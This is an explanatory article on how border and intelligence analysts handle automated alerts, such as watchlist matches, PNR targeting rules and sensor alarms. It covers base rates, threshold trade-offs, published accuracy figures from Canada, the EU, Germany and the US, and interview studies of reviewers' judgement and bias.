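# How analysts use automated threat alerts in border security and intelligence work

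## What does an automated border alert contain, and who acts on it?

Automated threat alerts are computer outputs that flag a person, item or event for border or intelligence staff. An alert can be a match with a name on a list, a numerical score, an alarm at a scanner or a written warning. Usually nothing happens to the traveller or parcel until a reviewer decides whether to dismiss the alert or pass it on. Intelligence services use similar software to sort documents, images and intercepted messages, and their analysts make much the same decision. Border control is the easier place to start because more of its procedure is public.

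Border agencies rely on alerts because officers can closely question only a small share of the people who cross. The Canada Border Services Agency (2026) counted 82.3 million travellers in 2025, and 34.2 million of them used an inspection kiosk. Kiosks give officers less chance to watch and talk to travellers. The *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* by NSIRA, the watchdog for Canada's security agencies, gives this as a reason the CBSA now depends more on assessments it makes before a plane lands.

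### What the airline sends

Alerts about air passengers mostly start from two sets of records. Advance Passenger Information (API) is the identity and document data that airlines collect at or before check-in: name, date of birth, gender, nationality and passport number. It includes little beyond what is in the passport. The Passenger Name Record (PNR) is the airline's booking file, which contains the itinerary, means of payment, contact details, seat and luggage information.

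In *Epistemic fusion*, Glouftsios and Leese (2022) studied the police and intelligence units that process PNR data in the European Union, where a 2016 directive requires airlines to hand over 19 categories of data on flights that cross the Union's outer border. On their account, the booking file is valuable to security staff because it records small choices that a passport does not, such as whether the passenger used a travel agency or the airline's website, paid in cash or by card, and flew direct or took connecting flights. But airlines keep the file to sell and manage seats. Its format varies and nobody has verified most of the contents, so a mistyped phone number, or a travel agent's address in place of the passenger's, can be used in the screening.

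The data arrive just early enough to be useful. Canadian rules required them no later than departure, according to *Canada Border Services Agency* (2017), a review by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada of how the agency screens air travellers for national security risks. That guarantees the agency seven hours before a seven-hour flight lands, but perhaps only one on a short flight from the United States.

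### The kinds of alert

A watchlist match occurs when passenger data agree with an entry on a list of known people or documents, such as wanted persons or stolen passports. The reviewer compares the traveller's details with the entry to determine whether both belong to the same person. This is easy with a passport number but hard with a common name transliterated from another alphabet. A confirmed match can lead to denied boarding, an arrest, or a discreet message to the agency that made the entry.

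To screen travellers who are not on a watchlist, agencies use targeting rules, which Canada calls scenarios. Each rule is a set of traveller or travel characteristics that together suggest a risk. When a booking meets a rule, the system produces a hit, a term also used for watchlist matches, and the reviewer sees the booking and the rule it met. More checks follow, and sometimes an examination on arrival. ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visa-exempt visitors, screens applications rather than bookings in the same way.

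A risk score rates a person or a shipment with a number or a grade. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* describes a risk-scoring tool for exports. The tool compares an exporter's declaration with historical records, shows officers the probability that the shipment breaks the rules, and flags missing or odd entries. Officers then choose which shipments to examine. The agency states that it will not use the tool to target individuals. Transport Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2024) covers a programme that assesses inbound air cargo before loading, when staff can still keep a dangerous parcel off the aircraft.

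Face matching compares a live photograph with the one in a passport or with a stored gallery. A reviewer sees the two images and some measure of their similarity, and can ask for more documents or question the person. Systems vary a lot in how many results a person reviews. At an automated passport gate, a successful match normally opens the gate, and an officer deals only with the failures. In Canada, a phone app verifies the identity and location of people who report remotely to the Canada Border Services Agency, but trained staff review every report, according to the agency's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2024) for the app.

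X-ray and sensor alarms flag objects. Software draws a box around a suspicious shape in the X-ray image of a bag, or a radiation detector sounds as a lorry drives past. The alarm shows the reviewer where to look but seldom what the object is. For example, ceramic tiles and bananas are radioactive enough to set off a sensitive detector. To find out, the reviewer studies the image again, repeats the scan or opens the container.

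Some systems give the officer a short machine-written summary of what several databases hold on a traveller. To check it, the officer has to open the underlying records, which uses up the time the summary saved. An officer at a land crossing with a queue of cars waiting will not do this often.

### How a targeting rule scores a traveller

Marta, an invented traveller, learns on a Tuesday that her uncle has died and flies out the next day. Her cousin pays cash for the return ticket at a neighbourhood travel agency. She checks in one suitcase. The cheapest connection runs through an airport where customs officers have recently caught several cocaine couriers. The points below are also invented, because agencies keep the real ones secret.

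| Characteristic in the booking | Points | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Booked less than 48 hours before departure | 20 | 20 |
| Paid in cash | 25 | 25 |
| Connects through the airport with recent seizures | 30 | 30 |
| One-way ticket | 20 | 0 |
| No checked bag | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 75 |

If the agency has set the threshold at 70, Marta is a hit. If the cousin had used a bank card, Marta would have scored 50 and the system would not have flagged her. In general, the score is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is 1 if the booking shows the characteristic and 0 if it does not, and each w is the number of points for that characteristic. The system produces a hit when S reaches the threshold T.

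No setting of the threshold T would flag every courier and no one else. Suppose a real courier takes the same connection but has a return ticket, a suitcase, a card payment and a booking made a month ahead, so he scores 30. The agency could catch him by lowering the threshold to 30, but it would also get a hit on every other passenger who changes planes at that airport. Raising the threshold to 80 would avoid flagging Marta, but it would also miss any courier who scores 75.

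Canada used cumulative scores for air passengers until it brought in scenarios in 2010. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Advance Passenger Information / Passenger Name Record Program (API/PNR)* explains that a traveller must meet all of a scenario's criteria to match it. Marta's return ticket means she doesn't match a scenario of "cash, that airport, one-way", however suspicious the rest of her booking is. She does match a scenario of "late booking, that airport", even if her cousin pays by card. NSIRA found that some scenarios had conditions so broad, such as travelling on a passport, that they hardly reduced the number of people caught, and that others relied largely on characteristics close to national origin.

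In both versions an analyst writes the rule. Canadian analysts draw on recent seizures, reports from liaison officers abroad, bulletins from partner agencies and the news. Alternatively, a program can learn the rule from records of earlier travellers, each labelled with what officers found. It adjusts the points so that the totals separate smugglers from everyone else as well as possible. People still choose the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold. Someone can explain a written rule to a reviewer by saying, for example, that the airport is worth 30 points because of the seizures there in March, but the only reason available for a learned rule may be that the combination went with seizures in the past.

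Another problem with learned rules is that labels exist only for people whom officers examined. If officers mostly searched passengers from one region, most of the recorded smugglers will come from that region, and the program will award points for it. Written rules have the same problem, since the seizures that analysts study come from the same searches. In practice, agencies mix the two methods. At the Canada Border Services Agency's targeting centre, data scientists develop risk indicators and predictive models from the agency's stored records, while analysts write scenarios.

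### From the booking to the examination room

NSIRA says "Targeting Officers" do the desk work in Canada and doesn't distinguish between ranks. In Marta's case, we assume that a junior analyst makes the checks and a senior analyst signs off.

1. The airline sends Marta's API and PNR data, and software compares them with every active scenario. If she matches none, the process ends, and no person has looked at her. The people with influence at this point are those who wrote the scenarios, weeks or months earlier.
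2. She matches one, and the junior analyst opens the hit. The analyst queries government databases, searches the web and social media, and may ask other departments or US Customs and Border Protection for information. If the results explain the booking, the analyst can clear her. The Canadian term for this is "negation".
3. If doubts remain, the file goes to the senior analyst, who can also clear her or can issue a "target", a notice to the arrival airport to send her to secondary examination. The target carries a short account of the suspected risk. It does not mean that anyone has found her in breach of the law.
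4. The port officer reads the account and questions Marta, at first in general terms and then more pointedly if her answers raise suspicion. The officer can let her go after two minutes. The officer can also search her luggage, and her phone if a manager approves.

Most hits go no further than an officer's assessment. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that between January 2016 and January 2017, 188 national security scenarios led to initial assessments of about 60,000 travellers, and officers issued 552 targets, fewer than one for every hundred travellers assessed. Across the whole air programme, which also covers migration and contraband, NSIRA reports that 15 percent of the passengers selected for a full assessment in 2019–20 became targets. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NSIRA's also includes passengers whom officers had picked by hand.

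In the manual route, an officer chooses a flight from the day's arrivals and then chooses names from its passenger list, without any alert. Of the 83 targets from early 2021 in NSIRA's sample, 59 began this way. The officer relies on a mental model of a risky passenger instead of a scenario, and this leaves less of a record.

For national security scenarios, the Canadian agency automatically queried US Customs and Border Protection about every person who matched, so it sent travellers' details to the United States before an analyst had decided whether to dismiss the alert. The Privacy Commissioner worried that partner agencies might keep data on people whom Canada had cleared. Travellers can ask the Canadian agency for a copy of their API and PNR data and request corrections, but they cannot find out which scenario they matched.

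### The systems in use, and the official account of the human's part

Canada's scenario targeting has the clearest official description. According to the Canada Border Services Agency, a match makes the traveller a potential risk "requiring review by a targeting officer". The match alone does not decide the outcome. Canada aligned this method with the Automated Targeting System of US Customs and Border Protection after the two governments committed in 2011 to harmonise how they screen international travellers.

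The UK Home Office has been developing Cerberus with the defence company BAE Systems. The system combines travel, immigration, police and commercial data to flag people who are not on any watchlist, and rates them red, amber or green. In 2022 and 2023, the people building it described a sequence much like the Canadian one, in which Cerberus generates a lead, a targeting team keeps or discards it, and frontline officers act on the leads that are kept. Its first rules came from interviews with staff about what they considered risky. Machine learning was later to adjust the weights of those rules, and perhaps eventually to propose new ones, which people would vet. Officials insisted that nobody would be examined solely because a machine had recommended it.

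Canada's newest tool, the Traveller Compliance Indicator, is used at land crossings, where there are no airline data to draw on. Just over half of the travellers the border agency counted in 2025 came by road, and the agency does not assess them before they arrive. CIC News' *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (2025) reports that the tool gives the officer at the booth a "compliance score" to help decide whom to send for secondary examination. The agency has piloted it at six land crossings since 2023 and plans to have it at all land crossings by late 2027. In CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’* (2025), an agency spokesperson called it "a real-time summary of available data" and said that the officer decides whom to refer. The agency expects the tool to reduce the number of examinations that find nothing.

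The Indicator leaves much less room for review than scenario targeting. A targeting officer has the length of a flight to check several databases, while an officer at a land crossing has a score on the screen and a driver waiting, and nobody else looks at the case before the referral. In both settings, official statements cover who has the authority to decide. Researchers had to do fieldwork in targeting centres to find out how analysts use that authority.

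### Words for being wrong, and for trusting

Marta's hit is a false alert, meaning an alert on a person or item that poses no threat of the kind sought. So a hit from a cocaine rule is still false if the port officer finds undeclared sausage in her suitcase. Agencies do not always count false alerts this way. The Privacy Commissioner found that Canada judged its national security scenarios partly by the immigration problems and contraband they uncovered.

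A miss is a real threat that gets through, either because the system does not flag it (the courier with 30 points) or because the reviewer dismisses the alert.

An override is a decision by the reviewer that goes against the system's output, such as clearing someone with a bad score or sending a driver with a good one to secondary inspection. The number of overrides depends on what an alert is taken to recommend. Canadian officers overrode more than 99 percent of the national security scenario hits in 2016 if a hit is a recommendation to examine the traveller, but none if it is a recommendation to take a closer look. A high rate of dismissal is therefore weak evidence that reviewers distrust a system.

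Officers may trust the compliance score more or less than they rely on it, since trust is an attitude and reliance is an action. An officer who thinks the score is worthless may follow it anyway, because she would have to explain herself to a supervisor if she ignored it and something went wrong. A colleague who believes in the score may still wave a flagged car through at the end of a long shift. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of officers' decisions.

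Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who spoke to CP24 about the Compliance Indicator, expects officers at Canadian land crossings to defer to the tool even though the decision is formally theirs. He based this forecast on general knowledge of how people behave with such systems and had no data on these officers. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is discarding an output when relying on it would give better results. A single decision is not enough to identify either error. An analyst is right to clear Marta, for example, but might let couriers through by clearing everyone with 75 points.

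A reviewer's trust in the system should be calibrated, rising and falling with how accurate the system is on the case at hand. Such a reviewer takes a watchlist match on a passport number much more seriously than a match on a common surname, even when both appear on the screen in the same red box. If the system does well on cases where the reviewer does poorly, and the reviewer can tell which cases those are, the two may achieve complementarity, a better result than either could reach alone.

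How far to trust a hit also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real threats among everyone screened. At a border that share is usually tiny, and it does not appear on the reviewer's screen.

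## How many alerts are right?

Most alerts about rare threats are false, even when the system is accurate. Suppose 1,000,000 travellers fly into a country and 100 of them are cocaine couriers. A system flags 90 percent of the couriers and 1 percent of everyone else. That gives 90 true alerts and leaves 10 couriers unflagged. It also gives 9,999 false alerts, because the other travellers far outnumber the couriers. Reviewers receive 10,089 alerts, and about 0.9 percent of them are right.

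It is easy to hear "1 percent" and conclude that an alert is 99 percent likely to be right. But 1 percent is the share of ordinary travellers whom the system flags, and the reviewer needs to know what share of flagged travellers are ordinary. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it requires the base rate:

share of alerts that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate (0.0001), t is the share of real targets that the system flags (0.9), and f is the share of everyone else that it flags (0.01). The result is 0.0089. The alert is still informative, because it raises the chance that a traveller is a courier from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112.

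Catching more couriers would hardly change the share of alerts that are right. If the system flagged all 100, the share would be 1.0 percent. Cutting f to 0.1 percent would raise it to 8 percent. The base rate matters just as much. On a route where one passenger in a hundred was a courier, 48 percent of alerts would be right even with f unchanged.

### What a reviewer can do with 10,089 alerts

A reviewer who dismisses every alert is correct 99.1 percent of the time but catches no couriers. A more careful colleague might keep 90 percent of the true alerts and clear 95 percent of the false ones. She would pass on 81 couriers and about 500 ordinary travellers, and miss 9 couriers. Her decisions would be correct 95 percent of the time, which is a lower rate than the first reviewer's. To tell the two apart, an agency has to count misses separately, which is hard because a courier who has been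 cleared leaves the airport like any other traveller.

Real couriers make up 0.9 percent of the alerts the careful reviewer receives and 14 percent of the people she refers for examination. Officers at the airport will still find nothing in about six of every seven examinations. Of the 100 couriers, 19 get through, 10 because the system never flagged them and 9 because she dismissed the alert.

At three minutes an alert, the work takes about 504 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts, which is roughly six hours of review for each courier passed on. Three minutes is optimistic if the reviewer has to query several databases and search the web, as the analyst did in Marta's case. On average, a true alert comes up once every five and a half hours, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from the 111 false ones around it.

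### Moving the threshold

An agency that cannot spare 504 hours can raise the alert threshold. The table shows the effect, assuming travellers' scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for couriers and one for everyone else, with averages 3.6 standard deviations apart. The averages must be that far apart for a system to flag 90 percent of couriers and only 1 percent of other travellers.

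| Ordinary travellers flagged | Couriers flagged | Couriers missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 2 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 2,505 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 504 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 54 |
| 0.01% | 46 | 54 | 100 | 32% | 7 |

In the 5 percent row, analysts find 8 more couriers than in the 1 percent row but spend 2,000 more hours on review, about 250 for each additional courier. At 0.01 percent, one person can finish the review in a day and nearly a third of the alerts are right, but more than half of the couriers get through without anyone looking at them.

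The best row depends on how much harm a miss would do. An agency might accept 50,000 false alerts to keep a bomb off an aircraft, but not to find undeclared sausage. Only a better system, one that moves the two curves further apart, reduces both kinds of error at once. An agency can get a high share of correct alerts just by setting a high threshold, so a high share doesn't by itself show that a system is good. The published figures have this limitation because agencies can count false alerts but mostly don't know how many threats they missed.

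### Published figures for air passengers

The best-known figure comes from *Ligue des droits humains*, the 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on the EU's PNR directive. The Court noted that individual review found at least five out of six people flagged by automated processing in 2018 and 2019 to be incorrect matches. It relied on a European Commission working document (2020), which reports that automated processing flagged 0.25 percent of passengers in 2018 and 0.59 percent in 2019. Reviewers passed on 0.04 percent of passengers to the police and other authorities in 2018 and 0.11 percent in 2019. They therefore dismissed about 84 percent of matches in 2018 and 81 percent in 2019, so "at least five out of six" (83 percent) is slightly too strong for 2019.

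The Commission presented these numbers as evidence that PNR screening is well targeted. The Court treated them as a weakness and said the system's suitability depends on people checking the results properly. The Commission was considering dismissed matches as a share of all passengers, while the Court was considering them as a share of all matches. In 2019 they concerned fewer than one passenger in 200 but made up four-fifths of the matches reviewers had to check.

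Reviewers judged about one match in six sound enough to pass on, far more than the 0.9 percent in the invented example. One likely reason is that the European figures include watchlist matches, where the system looks for a particular person and the usual error is a shared name. Passing review is also a lower standard than being a real threat.

Germany publishes enough data to follow alerts further. The figures below come from *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the government's answer to a parliamentary question. They cover 176.9 million passengers, with frequent flyers counted more than once.

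| German passenger screening, 2025 | Cases | Share of flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 247,042 | 100% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer and passed on | 100,406 | 41% |
| Wanted person found and action taken | 12,819 | 5% |
| Arrests (included in the row above) | 1,556 | 0.6% |

The share of alerts that were right was 41 percent, 5 percent or 0.6 percent, depending on what counts as right. An arrest is too strict a test, because many watchlist entries are requests for something else, such as a search, discreet observation or a refusal of entry. The 5 percent is a minimum, because the government has no data on what came of the 76,204 passed-on alerts that concerned wanted objects (presumably mostly passports and identity cards). The share that reviewers confirmed seems stable. It was 42 percent in 2024, based on figures in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben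 zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

These results show very little about targeting rules, because rules ("patterns" in Germany) produced only 4,615 of the 2025 cases, under 2 percent, and the government did not say how many of those its reviewers confirmed. Germany seems to use rules sparingly, with 83 active in October 2025. Under Canada's national security scenarios, fewer than one flagged traveller in a hundred became a target. That is much closer to the invented example, as one would expect when a system searches for unknown people.

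The German workload looks manageable. The reviewing unit had 100 posts, all filled, and about 2,500 flagged cases per post in the year, though its staff also answer search requests from the police and other agencies.

### Ground sensors on the US border

Alerts at a land border can arrive faster than anyone can check them. The US Border Patrol buries seismic and magnetic sensors near crossing routes. When something sets one off, a dispatcher sees the alert and radios an agent, who drives out to look. Inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General analysed every alert recorded in six border sectors over five 24-hour periods in April and May 2005 for *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005).

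In the three sectors on the Mexican border, sensors produced 29,710 alerts, or one every 44 seconds in an average sector. Only 252 ended in an apprehension. Nobody established the cause of 62 percent of the alerts, because the dispatcher could not pass on the alert in time, no agent was free, or the agent arrived too late. When agents or dispatchers did find the cause, 92 percent of the alerts were due to something other than an illegal crossing. Most of these came from local traffic, trains and animals, which the sensors could not distinguish from people on foot. The remaining 8 percent were illegal crossings, and agents caught people in about a quarter of those cases.

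The inspectors assumed that a small percentage of the unexplained alerts were also crossings. This is plausible, but agents may have gone first to the alerts that looked most promising, which would leave fewer crossings among the unexplained ones. Sectors also labelled alerts inconsistently. One labelled 10,252 alerts "Unidentified" and almost none "Not Available", while another labelled 7,503 "Not Available" and none "Unidentified".

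On the quieter Canadian border, the three sectors had 2,077 alerts and 5 apprehensions. Staff found the cause of 93 percent of the alerts, so a shortage of agents does not explain the low number of apprehensions. Fewer than 2 percent of all alerts were known to be crossings. Traffic and terrain differ between the two borders, but a lower base rate would produce this pattern.

The cameras could not detect movement by themselves. A camera record existed only if a dispatcher had already noticed something suspicious on a screen, so crossings that dispatchers missed left no record. In the southern sectors, 98 percent of the 155 camera records concerned people who were crossing or about to cross. That was far better than the result for sensors, but the DHS Office of Inspector General warned that the comparison was misleading because of how camera records were created. At one site a single dispatcher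 handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras, which she steered with three keyboards.

None of the sector officials the inspectors interviewed said they analysed how accurate the alerts were. More than a decade later, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Border Patrol still lacked good enough data to determine what its surveillance technology contributed.

### Why people miss rare targets

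The careful reviewer in the invented example kept 90 percent of the true alerts, but she might not manage this with so few of them in the queue. A long run of false alerts can lower her trust in the system. People also miss a larger share of targets (the items they are looking for) when targets are rare, even if they search without an alert system. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the low prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which they varied how many of the images contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Experience does not seem to prevent the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites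 later studies that found it in trained radiologists and transport security officers.

People have thresholds too, which is part of the explanation. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such tasks, separates a searcher's sensitivity from her criterion. Sensitivity is how well she can tell targets from everything else, like the distance between the two curves in the threshold example. The criterion is how much evidence she needs before she says "present". In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1 to 30 percent of trials to one with targets in about half. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Sensitivity did not reliably change, and professionals did not reliably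 differ from novices.

Wolfe's group later tried several ways of helping people find rare targets, such as making them respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only one method worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The group inserted short bursts of trials with frequent targets and told participants after each trial whether they were right. Participants then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as a shift in criterion would produce.

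People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which participants answered "absent" sooner and looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. A screener can therefore miss a knife by never looking at it, before applying any criterion for what counts as a threat. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from 2026, offers a different explanation, that searchers' attention drifts from the task more often when targets are rare.

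Suppose the careful reviewer's criterion shifts until she discards 30 percent of the true alerts instead of 10 percent. She now passes on 63 couriers and dismisses 27. If her sensitivity stays the same, and under the same bell-curve assumption, she also passes on only about 80 ordinary travellers instead of 500. The share of her referrals that are right rises from 14 to 44 percent. Port officers would be pleased with her, and an agency that tracked only the success rate of examinations would record an improvement, even though 18 more couriers had got through.

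The real shift could be smaller. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with the largest effects in the smaller studies, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5 percent of trials, and few went below 1 percent. The system in the example flags only some travellers, which raises the share of couriers from 0.01 percent of all travellers to 0.9 percent of the reviewer's queue. That helps her, but 0.9 percent is still at the low end of the range the experiments covered.

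Another difference is that border staff rarely find out quickly, if at all, whether they were right. The shift was larger in experiments where participants learned this after every trial. In one face-matching experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way, counting more borderline cases as members of a category as examples of it became rarer.

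This could matter for targeting analysts, because reading a booking file is closer to classification than to searching an image. An analyst who seldom sees a courier and seldom hears how her cases ended might become more suspicious of ordinary bookings and pass on more false alerts, instead of missing more couriers. The pooled experiments don't show which is more likely, because they used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, but no booking files.

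## What do analysts do with an alert?

Analysts dismiss most alerts, often based on what they already know about names, routes and travellers. Agencies rarely let outsiders observe this work, so the evidence is mainly interviews and paperwork that watchdogs have the power to demand.

The closest account of the desk work is Hall's *Decisions at the data border* (2017), which draws on interviews with 25 people at a European targeting centre. Police, immigration and customs staff share an open-plan office there and screen airline data day and night. The centre let Hall interview staff during working hours but, for security reasons, did not let her observe their work. She also had to keep the centre's identity secret. Her evidence is therefore what staff said they did. Staff may hide their shortcuts from a visiting researcher, though several spoke frankly about theirs.

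Hall calls the centre's reviewers "processors". A junior processor opens a list of possible watchlist matches and decides whether each passenger is the person on the list, using visa and passport records where necessary. A senior colleague then checks the matches that the junior has verified and alerts the port of entry. On this description, nobody rechecks a match that the junior wrongly dismisses.

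### A score that processors distrusted

The system scored each possible match from 91 to 100. One processor told Hall that 91 meant "it's really not a match", and that even 100, which should have meant an exact match, sometimes didn't. The processor said this was because the system compares records character by character. It flags two people born in 2001 and 2011 as a possible match because their birth years differ by only one digit.

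If that explanation is right, the score measures how similar two records look, but the processor needs to know how likely they are to describe the same person. Two records with the same very common name can match perfectly and still describe different people. Two records with a rare surname, mistyped by one letter in one of them, score lower but may be more likely to describe the same person.

Processors dealt with poor matches quickly. One processor said that half the time you can go "select, select, select, bling, bling, bling" because the data are so bad. Another put on slippers and listened to music on night shifts while working through the list. At other times, staff had to keep pace with arriving flights, which they found stressful.

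Processors who click through alerts quickly aren't necessarily careless. They may have learned that a score of 91 is worthless, and so trust the score only as much as they should. But processors who had stopped looking at the alerts would describe their work in much the same way, and Hall had no data on misses to distinguish the two groups.

The centre's rules also gave processors a reason to dismiss doubtful matches. Staff told Hall that the most serious offence was to claim a hit and then handle it incorrectly. Missing a suspect was bad, but one processor thought that people who failed to notice something would "get away with it". A cautious employee might therefore clear a borderline match rather than claim it and risk a visible mistake in handling it.

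### What "an Afghan" would do

One dismissal in Hall's interviews shows how hard it is to separate expertise from prejudice. The system had matched a passenger on a flight to northern Iraq with an Afghan on a watchlist. Both had the name Mohammed Ali and the birth date 1 January 1990. The processor dismissed the match, explaining that thousands of people share that name and date, and that "an Afghan wouldn't want to go to Northern Iraq".

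The remark about the name and date draws on expertise. Officials often enter 1 January for people who know only the year of their birth, so a match on that date is much weaker evidence than a match on, say, 17 March. A score based on matching characters would not reflect this difference.

The remark about Afghans is a generalisation, and the processor did not mention checking it. Even if few Afghans make that journey, a man on a watchlist may not travel as most Afghans do. The processor could also have checked the passenger's nationality. API data include it, so the record should have shown whether he was travelling on an Afghan passport, though he could still have held another one.

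The generalisation does no harm on the common names that fill the list, but it could make the processor miss a good match on a rare one. Suppose 1,000 travellers share the name and date, and one of them is the wanted man. The chance that this passenger is the right one is 1 in 1,000 before the processor applies the generalisation. If she believes that an Afghan is a tenth as likely as the others to take this flight, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, but she would have dismissed the match either way. With a rare name and only two candidates, the same belief would cut the chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 11, which could decide the case by itself.

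### Looking beyond the hit

Processors also used their knowledge to build on an alert, which some called "enriching" it. One described checking a passenger list for a Mr Smith, a known cigarette smuggler, and noticing another Mr Smith on the same flight. A search on the second man, who wasn't on any watchlist, might turn up a worse travel history than the first man's. Such a search might lead an investigator to an accomplice, but it can also bring a stranger under scrutiny for sharing a suspect's surname.

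With hits from targeting rules, processors had no listed person to compare with the passenger, so they looked instead for an ordinary explanation for the booking. A frequent traveller on a budget airline to the Mediterranean could be a cigarette smuggler, a golfer or an expatriate. Late flights are cheap, which can explain an odd-looking midnight arrival with children. One processor would keep thinking about a route from São Paulo to Madrid to Australia until she found a reason for it, such as an employer with offices in all those places.

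This effort helps travellers whose lives the processor can imagine. Someone with an innocent but unfamiliar reason for travelling is more likely to remain under suspicion, and doesn't know there is anything to explain. The processor who pursued every detail admitted to being perhaps a bit extreme and not knowing what the rest of the team did. So another processor could probably reach a different decision about the same booking.

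### Repairing data and adjusting rules

Before analysts can judge a booking, they have to decide whether to trust the data in it. Glouftsios and Leese interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021, nine of them in three of the EU's passenger information units, the national offices that screen PNR data. The others worked for Europol, the European Commission and a company that develops PNR systems. Few agencies were willing to talk. Two of the three units considered themselves among the most advanced in the EU, so other units may well do less than is described here. However, the interviewees said that their colleagues elsewhere had similar problems and procedures.

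When a passenger books a second seat, the words "extra seat" can end up in the surname field. One analyst described how the system had merged all these bookings into one passenger, "Mr Extra Seat", who seemed to be on seventy flights at once. Airport counter staff in a hurry sometimes type 11111111 as a passport number because the system requires a value. Analysts write rules to catch such entries and to catch two passengers on one flight with the same passport number.

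They then try to fix the booking by comparing it with API data, but that data may be unverified or missing. Passengers who check in online usually type in their own passport details, and those without a suitcase to drop off may never show their passport to airline staff. For flights within the Schengen area, where countries have abolished routine border checks, airlines do not collect API data.

If analysts cannot repair a record in time, they discard it. The system then doesn't check that traveller against the targeting rules, whatever the threshold. Data quality varies between flights, so some routes probably get much weaker screening than others. Figures on alert accuracy don't show these gaps because they count only screened records.

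The units combine several kinds of knowledge to write the rules. After a bombing, for example, the police might ask a unit to trace the bomber's earlier flights, and his route or travel agency could suggest conditions for a new rule. Software can also search old bookings for patterns. One interviewee imagined it picking out young women from one country, travelling alone on tickets bought the day before, who might be drug couriers. Large datasets contain many coincidences, so analysts compare such patterns with what they know about normal travel, such as seasonal routes and typical luggage weights. Rules often begin with a tip from police officers who know a particular smuggling network.

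The interviewees were cautious about how widely rules could be used. Couriers travel in repeated patterns, so a rule can describe them. One analyst said that a rule for sex offenders would not work, because they have no standard way of travelling.

Analysts test a draft rule on archived bookings to count the hits it would have produced. One interviewee's rule of thumb was no more than two flagged passengers per flight. On an aircraft with 200 passengers, that is 1 percent, the same rate at which the system in the courier example flags innocent travellers. If a rule produces too many hits, analysts raise the threshold, change the points or add a condition. For instance, a rule that flags everyone who books through a suspicious travel agency would include elderly customers who don't like booking online. Adding the traveller profile from a police investigation would exclude most of them.

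The two-passenger limit spares travellers pointless stops and keeps the number of hits manageable for airport officers. But the limit depends on how many people the airport can handle, not on how many couriers are on board. Counting hits in the archive also doesn't show how many real couriers a narrower rule would miss. By the time a hit reaches a reviewer, a colleague has already made a trade-off between missed couriers and false alerts. The units did not assume that the passengers who were still flagged were guilty. One interviewee said that "in most cases, the hits are good guys".

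### What the Canadian records could justify

NSIRA, the Canadian watchdog, had access that academics do not get: it could demand documents, and it saw a live demonstration at the targeting centre, where 92 full-time posts supported air passenger targeting. Its review covered November 2020 to September 2021. It focused on Marta's first step, choosing which passengers to assess, and used records of the later checks and the final targets to work out what had happened at that step.

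Of the 12 scenarios that NSIRA examined in detail, 11 lacked an adequate justification. The table shows what was wrong with the supporting documents.

| Problem | Scenarios affected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Did not mention at least one characteristic in the scenario | 11 |
| Did not show whether the pattern came from enough passengers | 11 |
| The agency could not find at least one cited document | 9 |
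| Relied on information more than five years old | 4 |
| Did not link the characteristics to any confirmed offence | 4 |
| Had no clear connection with the suspected offence | 3 |

One scenario drew on speculative claims in a newspaper opinion piece. The only well-supported scenario rested on a clear pattern in a large number of confirmed offences. Some of the unsupported characteristics were closely related to national origin, sex or age. As a group, the national security scenarios disproportionately affected one type of traveller, which the published version does not identify. Targeting officers had no specific training in human rights.

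The 11 scenarios may still have been useful despite their poor documentation. Much of the material behind them came from real enforcement cases, and the agency held a great deal of intelligence that nobody had assembled into a file. NSIRA therefore also looked at results. In many of the scenarios, fewer than 5 percent of the passengers who matched ended up in an examination that led to enforcement action or useful intelligence. Three of the 12 had produced no such result in two years, and many turned up problems other than the one they were meant to find.

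Among passengers who became targets, whether through a scenario or an officer's own choice, about a quarter of examinations produced a result. For the sampled scenarios, the rate ranged from 4.8 to 72.7 percent. These rates are hard to interpret because the agency did not track what officers found when they examined travellers at random. Targeting would add nothing if random examinations also produced a result a quarter of the time, but it would be more than twelve times better than chance if they did so 2 percent of the time. The pandemic also makes the rates harder to interpret because it changed who was flying and why.

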